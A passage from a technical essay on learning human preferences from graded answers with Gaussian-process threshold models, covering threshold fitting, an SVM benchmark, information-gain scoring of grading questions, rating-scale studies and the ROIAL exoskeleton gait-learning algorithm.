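The answer "above 0" merges grades 3 and 4, and its mean lies between theirs. A direct numerical reading of *f* with the same noise would still leave a standard deviation of 0.45, so grade 3 is almost as informative as that reading. Grade 4 leaves more uncertainty because it has no upper limit.

The Laplace approximation works very well for grade 3, whose two thresholds make the posterior nearly symmetric. It does worse for grade 4 and worst for the two-way answer, where the posterior has a long tail on one side. Extra grades therefore also make this less compute-intensive approximation safer, at least for answers in the middle of the scale.

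### Fitting the thresholds and the noise

The worked example assumed known thresholds, but nobody knows in advance how good a hotel room has to be before a particular guest calls it "good". Chu and Ghahramani fit the thresholds and the noise together with the kernel parameters by maximising the evidence, the probability of all the answers averaged over the prior:

$$p(\text{answers}) = \int p(\mathbf f)\prod_n P(y_n\mid f(x_n))\,d\mathbf f$$

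This integral has no closed form when the items' utilities are correlated. The Laplace approximation to its logarithm is

$$\ln p(\text{answers}) \approx -S(\hat{\mathbf f}) - \tfrac12\ln\det(I+KW)$$

where *S* is the same penalised sum as for comparisons, with the grade likelihood in place of Φ. Expectation propagation has its own approximation. In both cases, the optimiser follows the gradient of the evidence, and the thresholds must stay in order while it does so. The usual trick is to fit the lowest threshold and the logarithms of the distances between neighbouring ones, since any real value for a logarithm gives a positive distance.

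The values of *Z* in the worked example show how the evidence moves the thresholds. Before any answer, the model gives each item a 19% chance each of grades 1 and 4, and a 31% chance each of grades 2 and 3. If a guest graded many unrelated rooms and gave half of them grade 4, lowering the top threshold from 1 to 0 would raise the evidence.

Fitting the thresholds by maximising the evidence can go wrong when there are few answers. If the guest has never used grade 2, narrowing its interval leaves more of the utility scale for the neighbouring grades and raises the evidence, so the optimiser shrinks the interval to nothing. The model then predicts that the guest will never use that grade. A prior over the thresholds prevents this. *Pseudo-R2D2 prior for high-dimensional ordinal regression* (2025) derives such a prior from the share of answers the designer expects in each grade, which is much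 easier to guess than a position on the utility scale.

Sinnott, Karimi and Kohandel (2026), in *Probabilistic Counterfactual Inference for Discrete Outcomes in Gaussian-Process Causal Models*, put a Gaussian prior on the lowest threshold and on the logarithms of the distances between thresholds. They mistakenly describe the 2005 model as having fixed thresholds, but they do test how much accuracy is lost by learning them. With 500 simulated answers on a three-grade scale, the average error in the fitted grade probabilities, measured by total variation distance (which runs from 0 to 1), was 0.045 when the model was given the true thresholds and 0.049 when it learned them. In another simulation, the errors were 0.027 and 0.029. Learning the thresholds therefore reduces accuracy very little with 500 answers, though a person teaching a robot may give only twenty or thirty. The exoskeleton study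 described later fixes its thresholds in advance.

### The benchmark against support vector machines

Chu and Ghahramani compared their two versions, Laplace and expectation propagation, with an ordinal method based on support vector machines. That method also fits a function and a set of thresholds, but it maximizes the margins between neighbouring grades and does not give probabilities.

They made graded data from nine standard regression problems, such as predicting the fuel consumption of cars, house prices in Boston and the age of abalone, by dividing the target's range into five intervals of equal length. All three methods used a Gaussian kernel. The table gives the percentage of test items that received the wrong grade, averaged over 20 random training/test splits.

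| Data set | Training items | Support vector | GP with Laplace | GP with expectation propagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 30 | 57.3 | 54.2 | 54.2 |
| Pyrimidines | 50 | 41.5 | 39.8 | 36.5 |
| Triazines | 100 | 54.2 | 52.9 | 52.6 |
| Wisconsin breast cancer | 130 | 70.8 | 65.0 | 65.2 |
| Machine CPU | 150 | 17.4 | 16.5 | 16.8 |
| Auto MPG | 200 | 25.7 | 23.8 | 23.8 |
| Boston housing | 300 | 25.6 | 24.9 | 24.5 |
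| Stocks | 600 | 10.8 | 12.0 | 12.0 |
| Abalone | 1,000 | 21.6 | 21.5 | 21.6 |

The GP methods made fewer errors on every data set except Stocks, but most of the differences are small. The largest, on Pyrimidines and Wisconsin, are five to six percentage points. Results on the small sets varied a lot from split to split, with a standard deviation of 6 to 8 points on Pyrimidines. On Wisconsin, the support vector method's predictions were slightly closer to the right grade on average, off by 1.00 grades against 1.01 for both GP versions.

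Laplace and expectation propagation were within half a point of each other on every dataset except Pyrimidines. This is somewhat reassuring about the robotics systems that use Laplace, but the comparison covers only predictions. Houlsby and colleagues found a much larger loss in the choice of questions.

The paper also applies the model to collaborative filtering, which predicts people's ratings from those of others, and to gene expression. The grades in the nine benchmark sets come from cutting numbers at regular intervals, not from human judgements, so these sets can't show how much the model gains from learning thresholds when a person's grades are unevenly spaced.

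### What the thresholds settle

If the thresholds are known, adding ten to every utility would put every item in the top grade, which would contradict the answers. Grades therefore fix the zero point of *f*, whereas with comparisons it must be set by a convention such as the anchored kernel.

As an example, two golf shots have independent utilities under the prior, each with variance 1, and a person judges each shot with an error of standard deviation 0.5. Comparing the shots cuts the variance of the difference between their utilities from 2 to 0.98 and leaves the variance of their average at 0.5. If the person instead gives both shots grade 3, the variance of the difference falls to 0.50 and the variance of the average to 0.13. Grading takes two answers instead of one, but the person watches two shots either way.

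When the thresholds are unknown, the zero point is again arbitrary, because adding ten to every utility and every threshold leaves all the probabilities unchanged. The answers still show where each item lies relative to the thresholds, which is usually what one wants to know. The scale is arbitrary too. The likelihood depends only on (*b* − *f*)/*c*, so doubling the utilities, the thresholds and the noise together leaves it unchanged.

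A designer therefore has to fix two quantities. Sinnott and colleagues set the prior mean to 0 and the noise to 1. Many programs set the lowest threshold to 0, a choice that Jackman, in *Models for Ordered Outcomes*, considers highly arbitrary and mostly a convenience for programmers. He points out that an analyst can sometimes express the thresholds in a meaningful unit, such as money or hours worked. *Identification and Scaling of Latent Variables in Ordinal Factor Analysis* (2025) discusses putting the hidden variable on the scale of the grades themselves. With five grades, for instance, one could fix the outer thresholds at 1.5 and 4.5, so that a utility of 3 is in the middle of the scale.

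Fixing these two quantities removes the exact ambiguity, but noise and utility can still be hard to separate. If the person grades each item once and the items are too different to inform one another, each grade depends on the sum of utility and error, so the evidence depends only on $\sigma_k^2+c^2$. The worked example used a prior variance of 1 and a noise variance of 0.25. Swapping them would explain the grades equally well, but grade 3 would then move the mean to 0.09 instead of 0.37. To tell noise from utility, the learner needs repeated grades of the same item or grades of similar items, where consistency suggests low noise.

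Letting the thresholds differ between contexts or people adds more ambiguity. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), which deals with graded answers about text, notes that if the spacing of the thresholds can vary freely from prompt to prompt, it can absorb changes in the scale of the noise. The zero point is similarly ambiguous when a model pools answers from several people. A guest who calls most rooms "good" may like most rooms or may just have a low threshold for the word, and it is impossible to tell which from the grades alone.

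### Treating grades as numbers

To avoid these difficulties, a designer might ignore the thresholds, treat the grades as measurements of utility and use the closed-form GP posterior. This can work well. In the worked example, grade 3 could be coded as 0.5, the middle of its interval. The noise variance is then 0.33, which is the original 0.25 plus 1/12 for rounding to an interval of width 1. The posterior has a mean of 0.38 and a standard deviation of 0.50, almost exactly the correct result. Grade 4, coded as 1.5, gives a mean of 1.13 and a standard deviation of 0.50. The correct values are 1.29 and 0.61, so both are a little too low.

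In *Active Reward Learning* (2014), Daniel, Viering and colleagues used this approach to teach a robot to grasp. They wanted more information than the single bit a comparison provides, and cited a review which found that people can convey about 1.6 to 3.9 bits, or roughly 3 to 15 distinguishable levels, when they judge something along one dimension. An expert rated grasps with any number from −1000 to 1000, and the GP treated the rating as the true reward plus Gaussian noise. The features were the forces at the robot's fingertips.

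The robot learned its movements and its reward model at the same time. After each batch of attempts, the system picked the attempt that seemed most likely to beat the best one rated so far. It requested a rating only if the expert had not already rated that attempt and the model's uncertainty about it exceeded the estimated rating noise by a set factor. In simulated reaching tasks, raising this factor from 1.3 to 1.5 halved the number of ratings with only a moderate loss of performance. Most simulations used a programmed expert that reported the true reward with Gaussian noise, as the model assumes, but a human expert produced similar learning curves.

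In the test on a physical robot, a five-fingered hand had to pick up a cardboard box weighted with metal bars, without seeing it. The robot made 150 attempts in each of three trials and learned a good grasp in all three. It requested 6 ratings in the first trial, 12 in the second and 27 in the third, when a thumb joint broke and the robot had to find a new grasp. With a simple hand-written reward based on total finger force, the robot learned to lift the box but did not keep it upright. Using the reward model from the first trial, the robot also learned to grasp a wooden pestle with no new ratings.

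So numerical ratings can teach a real robot with very few questions. But Daniel and colleagues didn't compare their model with an ordinal one, so the experiment can't show whether thresholds would have helped. An expert with 2,001 numbers to choose from can also express a large gap in quality by giving ratings that are far apart, whereas someone with three or four grades is limited to the scale's fixed spacing.

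Śliwa and Adamczyk (2026) directly compared numerical and ordinal methods in *Application of machine learning to monster level prediction in tabletop RPG*. They tested 16 models on predicting the level of monsters in the game Pathfinder from attributes such as armour and strength. A random forest (an average of many decision trees) that treated levels as numbers and rounded its predictions had an average error of 0.12 levels, with every level weighted equally. The GP threshold model had an error of 0.28.

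This is stronger evidence about forests than about thresholds. Two ordinal versions of the random forest had errors of 0.14 and 0.15, so treating the labels as ordered did not help the forest, but among linear models it reduced the error from 0.37 to 0.32. The data also suited numerical methods, because there were thousands of monsters, more than twenty levels and little disagreement about the right answer. A person teaching a robot, by contrast, gives a few dozen noisy answers on a scale of perhaps three to five grades.

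Equal spacing works if the system only needs to rank individual items and the noise is the same for all of them, because the expected grade then rises with utility even if the thresholds are uneven. It can produce the wrong ranking when the system averages grades. Daniel and colleagues used a scale of this kind to present their results, though not to train the robot: −1 for a failed grasp, 0 for a stable grasp that turned the object, and 1 for a good one. On this scale, a robot that always turns the object averages 0, and a robot that gets 60% of its grasps right and drops the rest averages 0.2. But if the object is a full glass and a drop should count as −5, the second robot averages −1.4 and should rank below the first.

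Liddell and Kruschke (2018), in *Analyzing ordinal data with metric models*, show that such reversals are a general risk when analysts treat ordered answers as numbers. Doing so can also lead analysts to find effects that don't exist or miss real ones, and averaging several answers doesn't solve the problem. In the three psychology journals they surveyed, every article that mentioned Likert scales and analysed ordinal data used a numerical model. They recommend ordered probit models, which have the same likelihood as the GP threshold model. Bürkner and Vuorre (2019) give a tutorial on fitting such models.

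Treating grades as numbers also causes errors when a system combines grades with comparisons. Suppose earlier comparisons put an item's utility at 3, with a standard deviation of 0.5, far above the top threshold of 1. The person now gives it grade 4. Under the threshold model, the estimate stays at 3.00 because this grade was almost certain. A learner that reads grade 4 as a measurement of 1.5 with noise 0.5 lowers its estimate to 2.25, even though the item received the best possible grade.

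The threshold model gets the spacing of its thresholds by measuring the width of each grade against the person's errors. A grade is wide if a long run of items almost always receives it between the two borders where the person hesitates. This works only if the errors are equally large at both borders. If a person notices tiny differences between bad gaits but can hardly tell good ones apart, the fitted thresholds will be unevenly spaced because of this difference in precision rather than a real difference in the widths of the grades.

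## Choosing the next question when an answer has several levels

Before asking, a learner can use the threshold model to predict how a person will grade an item. It can then score a grading question as it scores a comparison, by taking the entropy of the answer and subtracting the entropy that would remain if *f* were known.

### The score of a grading question

Suppose the current posterior gives the utility of an item a mean *m* and a variance *v*, and the person grades with noise *c*. The predicted probability of grade *j* is

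$$p_j = \Phi\left(\frac{b_j-m}{\sqrt{v+c^2}}\right)-\Phi\left(\frac{b_{j-1}-m}{\sqrt{v+c^2}}\right)$$

which is the quantity *Z* from expectation propagation. Writing $P(j\mid f)$ for the probability of grade *j* when the utility is *f*, the information gain is

$$I = -\sum_{j=1}^{r}p_j\log_2 p_j \;-\; \int \mathcal N(f;m,v)\left[-\sum_{j=1}^{r}P(j\mid f)\log_2 P(j\mid f)\right]df$$

For binary answers, Bıyık and colleagues use a closed formula based on a bell curve. With more grades, the integral has no such formula, but its only variable is *f*, so a computer can approximate it by summing over about 25 evenly spaced values of *f*.

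To get the maximum of $\log_2 r$ bits from an answer with *r* levels, the learner must consider all *r* grades equally likely, and the person must never hesitate between two of them. Real questions usually fail on both counts. Hesitation also sets a limit that extra grades cannot lift. The person chooses a grade from their impression of the item, which is *f* plus an error, so the grade can't reveal more about *f* than the impression does. For a Gaussian posterior, the impression carries

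$$\tfrac12\log_2\left(1+\frac{v}{c^2}\right)\text{ bits.}$$

With *v* = 1 and *c* = 0.5 this is 1.16 bits, whether the scale has ten levels or a thousand.

### Two items and four grades

The earlier examples used thresholds of −1, 0 and 1 and noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. The posterior for item A has mean 0 and variance 1, so the predicted probabilities of grades 1 to 4 are 0.19, 0.31, 0.31 and 0.19. Their entropy is 1.95 bits, almost the maximum of 2. If *f* were known, the answer would still have an average entropy of 1.05 bits, because the grades are only twice as wide as the standard deviation of the noise. The gain is 1.95 − 1.05 = 0.90 bits.

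Item B has mean 1.5 and the same variance. The probabilities are now 0.01, 0.08, 0.24 and 0.67, with an entropy of 1.24 bits. Subtracting the average remaining entropy of 0.63 leaves a gain of 0.61 bits.

If the person could only say whether an item was above or below 0, A would give 0.54 bits and B only 0.25. The learner already assigns a 91% probability to the answer "above" for B. Four grades are more useful for B because they also show whether it is above 1, which is still uncertain.

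The table also includes an eight-grade scale, with thresholds every 0.5 from −1.5 to 1.5, and the limit for a scale with unlimited levels. All gains are in bits.

| Answer | Noise | Item A | Item B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above or below 0 | 0.5 | 0.54 | 0.25 |
| Four grades | 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.61 |
| Eight grades | 0.5 | 1.06 | 0.83 |
| Unlimited levels | 0.5 | 1.16 | 1.16 |
| Four grades | 1.0 | 0.41 | 0.32 |
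| Unlimited levels | 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

With a two-way label, B is worth less than half as much as A. With four grades it is worth about two-thirds as much, and with eight, more than three-quarters. A two-way label is informative only near its one threshold, so the learner has to keep asking about borderline items. More levels make a wider range of items worth asking about.

The number of answer levels can change which question the learner picks. Suppose a third item, C, also has mean 1.5 but a standard deviation of 1.7, perhaps because it is unlike anything the person has judged. With two-way labels, the learner would ask about A, which gives 0.54 bits against 0.51 for C. With four grades, it would ask about C, which gives 0.97 bits against 0.90 for A.

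### When a finer scale stops paying

If the noise stays the same, a finer grading scale can't reduce the information, because the learner could merge grades 1 and 2, and grades 3 and 4, to recover the two-way label. A finer scale does harm only if it makes people less consistent or slower.

If choosing among four grades doubles the noise from 0.5 to 1.0, the gain for item A falls from 0.90 to 0.41 bits, less than the 0.54 bits from a two-way label at the original noise. Adding more levels couldn't make up for this, since even an unlimited scale would give only 0.50 bits at that noise level. For A, four grades break even with two when their noise is about 0.82, so going from two grades to four is worthwhile if it raises the noise by less than about 60%.

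Going beyond four grades leaves much less room for extra noise in the person's answers. For item A, an unlimited scale with noise of 0.63 gives 0.90 bits, the same as four grades with noise of 0.5. A finer scale that makes the answers noisier by more than a little over a quarter therefore gives less information than four grades, however many levels it has.

Extra grades can tolerate more noise on item B, where four grades with a noise of 1.0 still give 0.32 bits, compared with 0.25 for the two-way label. Designers should therefore accept more noise in return for extra grades when they expect most items to lie well away from a single cut-off than when they expect them to cluster around it.

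### A grade and a comparison together

One trial can produce two answers. In Li, Tucker and colleagues (2020), in *ROIAL*, the algorithm behind the exoskeleton study described later, the person tries one new item at a time, grades it and may also compare it with the item before. Let *y* be the grade and *s* the outcome of the comparison. By the chain rule for information,

$$I(f;y,s) = I(f;y)+I(f;s\mid y)$$

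so the comparison contributes only what the grade has not already revealed. If the errors in the two answers are independent given *f*, this becomes

$$I(f;y,s) = I(f;y)+I(f;s)-I(y;s)$$

The last term is the information that the two answers give about each other. It is usually positive, because a new item that gets a high grade will probably win the comparison too, so adding the two separate gains overestimates the total.

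For example, suppose the new item is A and the learner already knows that the previous item has utility 0. The person's error on each item has a standard deviation of 0.5, so the comparison's noise has a standard deviation of 0.71. On its own, the grade gives 0.90 bits and the comparison 0.41. Together they give 1.03 bits because they share 0.27, so the comparison adds only 0.13 bits after the grade. It would usually add more if the learner were also unsure about the previous item, because the comparison would then give information about both.

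To compute the joint score, the learner needs the probabilities of all 2*r* combinations of answers, which is eight with four grades. Li and colleagues estimate them by sampling:

1. Draw many pairs of utilities, for the new item and the previous one, from the Laplace approximation to the posterior.
2. For each pair, multiply the probability of each grade by the probability of each comparison outcome, which gives 2*r* numbers that add up to 1.
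3. Average these numbers over all the pairs and compute the entropy of the result.
4. Compute the entropy for each pair separately, average these entropies, and subtract the average from the entropy in step 3.

The estimate is slightly too low on average, because a finite sample understates how much the plausible utilities disagree. With only one sampled utility, the estimate would always be zero.

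Multiplying the probabilities in step 2 assumes that the errors in the two answers are independent, which may be too optimistic. Someone who tries a gait once will probably base both answers on the same impression. If that impression is too favourable, the grade and the comparison will both be wrong in the same direction. In the example, if the person remembered the previous item without error, an impression above 0 would produce both a grade of 3 or 4 and a win in the comparison. The grade would already determine the comparison, so the comparison would add no information, but the formula would still count it as adding some.

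### What the greedy rule ignores

Li and colleagues also use the greedy rule, which considers only the next answer. This limitation matters more when trials include comparisons, because each item is compared with the one chosen before it. A very bad item may be worth grading, but the greedy score doesn't account for how little the next comparison would then teach the learner, since almost any item would beat a very bad one.

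Another limitation comes from the criterion itself. The score for a grade depends only on the item's own mean and variance. If an item unlike any other and an item with a hundred close neighbours have the same mean and variance, they get the same score, although grading the second would improve predictions for a hundred other items. This is an example of Bickford Smith and colleagues' criticism that information about the whole of *f* may never be used.

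The rule also assumes that all questions take equally long to answer. If one type takes longer than another, the learner should compare gains per minute. How much this changes the choice of question depends on how people answer.

### How many levels people can use

*Searching for the optimal number of response alternatives for the distress scale* describes an earlier review by Cox that framed the choice as a trade-off between signal and noise, much like the calculation above. The paper reports that Cox concluded that no single number of levels suits every purpose, that two or three levels carry too little information, and that more than nine aren't worthwhile.

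Preston and Colman (2000), in *Optimal number of response categories in rating scales*, had 149 people, mostly students, rate five aspects of the service at a shop or restaurant they had visited. Each person answered the same questions on scales with 2 to 11 levels and on a scale from 0 to 100, in random order. One to three weeks later, 129 of them did it again. The correlation between the two occasions was:

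| Levels | Test–retest correlation |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.88 |
| 3 | 0.86 |
| 4 | 0.89 |
| 5 | 0.91 |
| 6 | 0.92 |
| 7 | 0.93 |
| 8 or 9 | 0.94 |
| 10 | 0.93 |
| 11 | 0.92 |
| 101 | 0.90 |

The share of the variation that comes from inconsistency falls from 14% with three levels to 6% with eight or nine. The 101-level scale was significantly less consistent than those with eight or nine levels. Scales with two to four levels were also the worst at separating respondents who were satisfied overall from those who were dissatisfied, though not all of these differences were statistically significant. Respondents liked the ten-level scale best, closely followed by the seven- and nine-level scales.

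Newer work disputes the decline at the fine end. Yang, Sung and Chou (2026), in *How continuous is continuous enough?*, gave 3,434 junior high school students a career-interest questionnaire in ten formats, from five levels to a continuous line. The benefit of adding levels began to flatten around seven or eight, but the 101-level scale and the continuous line were the most reliable. They argue that some earlier studies underrated continuous scales by grouping answers into categories before analysing them. In *Psychometric benefits of self-chosen rating scales over given rating scales*, reliability was 0.64 to 0.67 with four levels and 0.72 to 0.82 with eleven. The finer scales worked better when people had chosen the scale themselves, so a robot might benefit from letting its teacher pick the number of levels.

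Evidence also suggests that people leave some levels unused or can't tell them apart. *Literature review to assemble the evidence for response scales* describes an analysis of health questionnaires that found four to six levels best. With more than six, the analysts usually had to merge some to get a good fit. *Rasch analysis of the Meaning in Life Questionnaire* found that several levels of a seven-level scale were redundant, and that the fitted thresholds were out of order on one part of the questionnaire. It recommends five or six levels. The GP model keeps its thresholds in order, so the same problem would probably appear there as a very narrow grade. Merging levels afterwards may do little harm. When *Comparison of two rating scales with the orofacial esthetic scale* reduced eleven-level answers about dental appearance to five levels, the answers lost some information but reliability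 hardly fell.

These studies mostly measure differences between people who each answer a fixed set of questions, while a reward learner needs one person to grade many items consistently. Some of their problems are therefore less serious here. *Using a Mixed IRT Model to Assess the Scale Usage* cites an estimate that personal habits, such as favouring extreme answers, explain up to 25% of the variation in scores, and a finding that these habits have more influence on six-level scales than on four-level ones. A model fitted to one person can account for a stable habit through its thresholds, but not for a change of standards halfway through a session. Such a change may be more likely with robots because the person doesn't yet know how good or bad the movements can get.

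Overall, the evidence supports about five to seven levels for a person who knows the range of items, and perhaps fewer for someone still learning it. This fits the calculation above, in which most of the gain comes from the first few levels.

### Ratings against comparisons

In the threshold model, a comparison is noisier than a grade because it includes errors on two items. Li and colleagues assume the opposite in their simulations. They argue that grading consistently requires a person to remember everything they have experienced, while a comparison involves only the current and previous items. Which assumption is right depends on how much people's standards drift. Several recent studies have asked the same people for both types of answer.

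In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) had 15 experts judge 150 Chinese paintings, with five experts for each of three categories. Each expert scored the 50 paintings in their category from 1 to 5 on five aspects, such as composition and colour. After a two-day break, each expert compared 612 pairs of the same paintings on the same aspects, with ties allowed. The experts agreed more closely on rankings derived from comparisons than on those derived from scores, with coefficients of concordance of 0.795 and 0.697 respectively (1 means perfect agreement).

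But in this test each painting has only one score per expert on each aspect and about 24 comparisons, so the comparisons had far more data behind them. A fairer test converts the scores into wins, ties and losses on the same 612 pairs. Agreement beyond chance (Fleiss' kappa) was then 0.373 for comparisons and 0.306 for scores. Agreement was higher for comparisons even though the experts had reference paintings to help keep their scores consistent. However, the experts had seen all the paintings by the time they compared them, which may have helped the comparisons. When shown the same pair twice, individual experts gave the same answer 78% to 93% of the time.

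Scoring took about 7 hours in total, or roughly 28 minutes per expert, while comparing took 108 hours, or roughly 7 hours per expert. A ranking from one expert's comparisons had an average correlation of 0.86 with the whole panel's comparison ranking. A ranking from three experts' scores, which took less than an hour and a half in total, had a correlation of 0.91 with the panel's ranking by scores. These figures use different reference rankings, and the study deliberately collected more comparisons than it needed for a good ranking, whereas an active learner would ask for far fewer. Even so, scoring seems to have been a much more efficient use of the experts' time.

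In *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), 51 lawyers judged legal documents that a language model had written at three intended levels of quality. For some tasks the lawyers scored each document against a detailed checklist, and for others they compared the documents in pairs. Comparisons put the better document first 66.9% of the time, compared with 54.2% for checklist scores and 50% for guessing. A comparison took a median of 1.92 minutes and a checklist 4.73.

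Two things weaken this as evidence against grades. A checklist requires many small decisions, whereas an ordinal label requires one overall judgement, so the study doesn't show how lawyers would have done with five simple grades. Better documents also tended to be longer. When the researchers reversed which document was longer in 300 further comparisons, they estimated that about two-thirds of the advantage over guessing was associated with length. Length may be part of quality in legal work, but the comparisons may have been fast partly because lawyers favoured the longer document.

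Results from smaller studies conflict. Minni, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments*, asked eight people how well captions described images. Raters agreed on 85% of the pairs implied by their 1–5 ratings, 95% of direct comparisons between different images and 90% of comparisons between captions for the same image. But many of the direct comparisons were easy because the researchers had paired captions of very different quality. In *Modeling Art Evaluations from Comparative Judgments* (2026), which kept data from five people, the correlation between raters was about 30% lower for comparisons than for ratings from 1 to 10.

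Two raters may disagree because their tastes differ, so disagreement between raters isn't the same as noise. A learner that models one person needs an estimate of how consistently that person answers, and few of these studies report this for both formats. High agreement between raters can also be partly due to chance. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), pairs of annotators used a five-level scale to rate how similar two texts were. Their ratings were within one level of each other in 78% to 84% of cases, depending on the aspect. Two people choosing levels at random would agree this closely 52% of the time.

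### Bits per minute

The studies that timed both formats found different patterns.

| Items | People | Time for a rating | Time for a comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image captions | 8 | 10.2 s | 9.5 s |
| Paintings, rated from 1 to 10 | 5 | 27.3 s | 10.7 s |
| Chinese paintings, five aspects at once | 15 | 12–46 s | 21–28 s |
| Legal documents, rated with a checklist | 51 | 4.73 min | 1.92 min |

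The first two rows give averages, the third gives the range of the experts' medians, and the last gives medians.

Suppose the learner can ask either for one of four grades for item A or for a comparison between two unrelated items with the same posterior as A. With an error of 0.5 on each item, the grade gives 0.90 bits of information and the comparison gives 0.54. The grade gives more information per unit of time if it takes less than 1.67 times as long as the comparison.

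At the speeds for image captions, the grade would give 5.3 bits per minute and the comparison 3.4. At the speeds for paintings rated from 1 to 10, the grade would give 2.0 bits per minute and the comparison 3.0. Even a scale with unlimited levels would give only 2.5 at that speed. The format that gives the most information per question can therefore give the least per minute, although these figures assume the same noise in every case, which the studies don't establish.

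The time people take to view or read an item often matters more than the time they take to answer. Minni and colleagues point out that their raters had to read two captions for each comparison, which hid much of the saving in decision time. When people judge robot movements, viewing time can favour grades over comparisons. If each movement lasts 20 seconds and each decision takes 3, a grade takes 23 seconds and a comparison of two new movements takes 43. Comparing each movement with the previous one, as Li and colleagues do, removes most of this difference.

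When items are long, answering extra questions about them takes little time compared with reading them. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven people read pairs of 450-word stories and rated them on six dimensions, which took a median of 5.2 minutes per pair. At 240 words a minute, reading alone would take nearly four of those minutes. Once someone has read both stories, giving two grades as well as a comparison would add only a few seconds, so even an answer that adds 0.13 bits, like the comparison in the earlier example, is worth asking for.

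## Grading the gaits of a walking exoskeleton

Wandercraft designed the Atalante exoskeleton so that people with completely paralysed legs can walk again. It has 12 motor-driven joints, three at each hip, one at each knee and two at each ankle, and it walks without crutches. An optimiser computes every gait in advance and ensures it is dynamically stable, but a stable gait can still feel frightening or uncomfortable to the wearer. Li and colleagues developed ROIAL (Region of Interest Active Learning) to learn how these gaits feel to a wearer. The algorithm combines a GP over utilities with ordinal labels, comparisons and active querying.

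### A map instead of a single best gait

Earlier work on the same exoskeleton focused on optimising the reward. *Preference-Based Learning for Exoskeleton Gait Optimization* introduced CoSpar, which searches for a wearer's preferred gait using comparisons and the wearer's suggestions for improvement. Such a search gathers most of its data near the best gait and provides little information about the rest.

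Li and colleagues wanted to learn the whole utility landscape, even if that meant less detail around the best gait. Their reason was partly scientific, since nobody understands well why wearers like some gaits and dislike others. In *User-aligned and Robust Bipedal Locomotion*, Li (2026) adds that a map relating gait features to comfort could also be of practical use, by predicting good gaits for people who have not gone through long trials.

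A complete map has an obvious drawback, which is that someone has to walk in the bad gaits. Li and colleagues therefore divide the gaits in two. The region of avoidance contains the gaits in the lowest grade, and the region of interest contains all the others. (A designer could also put the lowest two grades in the region of avoidance.) The aim is to make the following error small after a limited number of trials:

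$$\text{Error} = \sum_{x\,\in\,\text{region of interest}} \left|f(x)-\hat f(x)\right|$$

where $\hat f$ is the peak of the posterior. Under this measure, the learner gains nothing by finding out which of two unbearable gaits is worse.

The first gait is random, and the wearer only grades it. Every later round has five steps:

1. Update the posterior with all the grades and comparisons so far.
2. Draw a random subset of the gaits.
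3. Remove the gaits that seem to lie in the region of avoidance.
4. From those that remain, choose the gait with the highest joint information gain from a grade and a comparison.
5. Let the wearer walk in it, grade it and compare it with the previous gait.

Bıyık notes that the model could handle comparisons between any two gaits, but comparing each gait with the one before it is quicker and more natural for the person walking.

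### One posterior for both kinds of answer

The posterior multiplies the prior by one factor for each comparison and one for each grade:

$$p(f\mid\text{answers})\propto p(f)\prod_k g\left(\frac{f(\text{chosen}_k)-f(\text{rejected}_k)}{c_p}\right)\prod_n\left[g\left(\frac{b_{y_n}-f(x_n)}{c_o}\right)-g\left(\frac{b_{y_n-1}-f(x_n)}{c_o}\right)\right]$$

Here $y_n$ is the grade of gait $x_n$, and the prior has a squared exponential kernel. The last product is the 2005 threshold likelihood with a different link function, *g*.

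The comparisons form a chain, because wearers compare each gait only with the one before it and the one after it. With comparisons alone, a single skipped answer would break the chain, leaving only the kernel to connect the two parts. The grades put every gait on the same scale, so a missing comparison matters little. Wearers could decline to compare, and Bıyık explains that the learner then updates the posterior with only the grade.

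The comparisons are useful mainly within a grade. For example, suppose the wearer gives grade 3 to two unrelated gaits, with the thresholds used before (−1, 0 and 1), a prior variance of 1 and an error of 0.5 on each judgement. Each gait then has an expected utility of 0.37, so the expected gap between them is zero. If the wearer then says that the second felt better, the expected gap grows to about 0.4.

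### Why a sigmoid link

Chu and Ghahramani used the normal distribution function as the link. Li and colleagues use the logistic sigmoid, $g(x)=1/(1+e^{-x})$, because they found that noise with heavier tails worked better. With equal standard deviations, an error of more than four standard deviations in a given direction happens about once in 32,000 judgements under the normal distribution and once in 1,400 under the logistic.

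The derivatives show what difference this makes. Let $g_1$ and $g_2$ be the values of the sigmoid at the upper and lower thresholds of the reported grade. The slope of the log-likelihood and the grade's entry in the matrix *W* for the Laplace approximation are then

$$\frac{\partial\ln P}{\partial f}=\frac{g_1+g_2-1}{c_o},\qquad W=\frac{g_1(1-g_1)+g_2(1-g_2)}{c_o^2}$$

Both are simpler than their probit counterparts. The slope also never exceeds $1/c_o$ in size, whereas under the probit link it keeps growing with the distance between the utility and the reported grade. Suppose a wearer briefly loses their balance and gives the lowest grade to a gait that resembles several good ones. With the sigmoid, this answer pulls the gait's utility down with limited force, so the good grades given to similar gaits can outweigh it. That seems sensible for a learner with only a few dozen answers.

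### Thresholds fixed in advance

Li and colleagues set the thresholds $c_p$ and $c_o$ before the first trial and never change them. They say the learner could estimate the thresholds by maximising the evidence, but that this would take too much computation in a large space of gaits. With thirty or so answers, the estimates would probably be poor anyway.

Fixed thresholds give the map a definite zero point and unit, and a utility above the top threshold means "good" for every wearer. But the model will estimate utilities wrongly for someone whose grades are spaced differently. If a wearer calls almost every gait "neutral", the model has to place all these gaits in the fixed interval for that grade, even ones that feel very different to the wearer.

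The lowest threshold, $b_1$, also sets the prior probability that an untried gait falls in the region of avoidance. With a prior mean of 0, a prior variance of 1 and $b_1=-1$, that probability is 16%. If a wearer in fact dislikes half of the gaits enough to avoid them, the learner will underestimate the risk in every unexplored part of the landscape.

The noise setting $c_o$ also matters. If the wearer's grades are less consistent than $c_o$ implies, the posterior narrows too soon, and the learner may rule out a gait because of one noisy grade.

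### Which gaits the wearer may try

The prior covers every gait, and the computing time grows with the cube of the number of gaits. The exoskeleton study had 1,750 gaits and used a random subset of 500 in each round, which should take about 1/43 of the time that all 1,750 would. Choosing candidates at random loses little, because the best of *M* random gaits has, on average, a higher information gain than a share *M*/(*M* + 1) of all gaits. For five random gaits, that share is about 83%.

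A gait in the subset counts as part of the region of interest if

$$\mu(x)+\lambda\,s(x)>b_1$$

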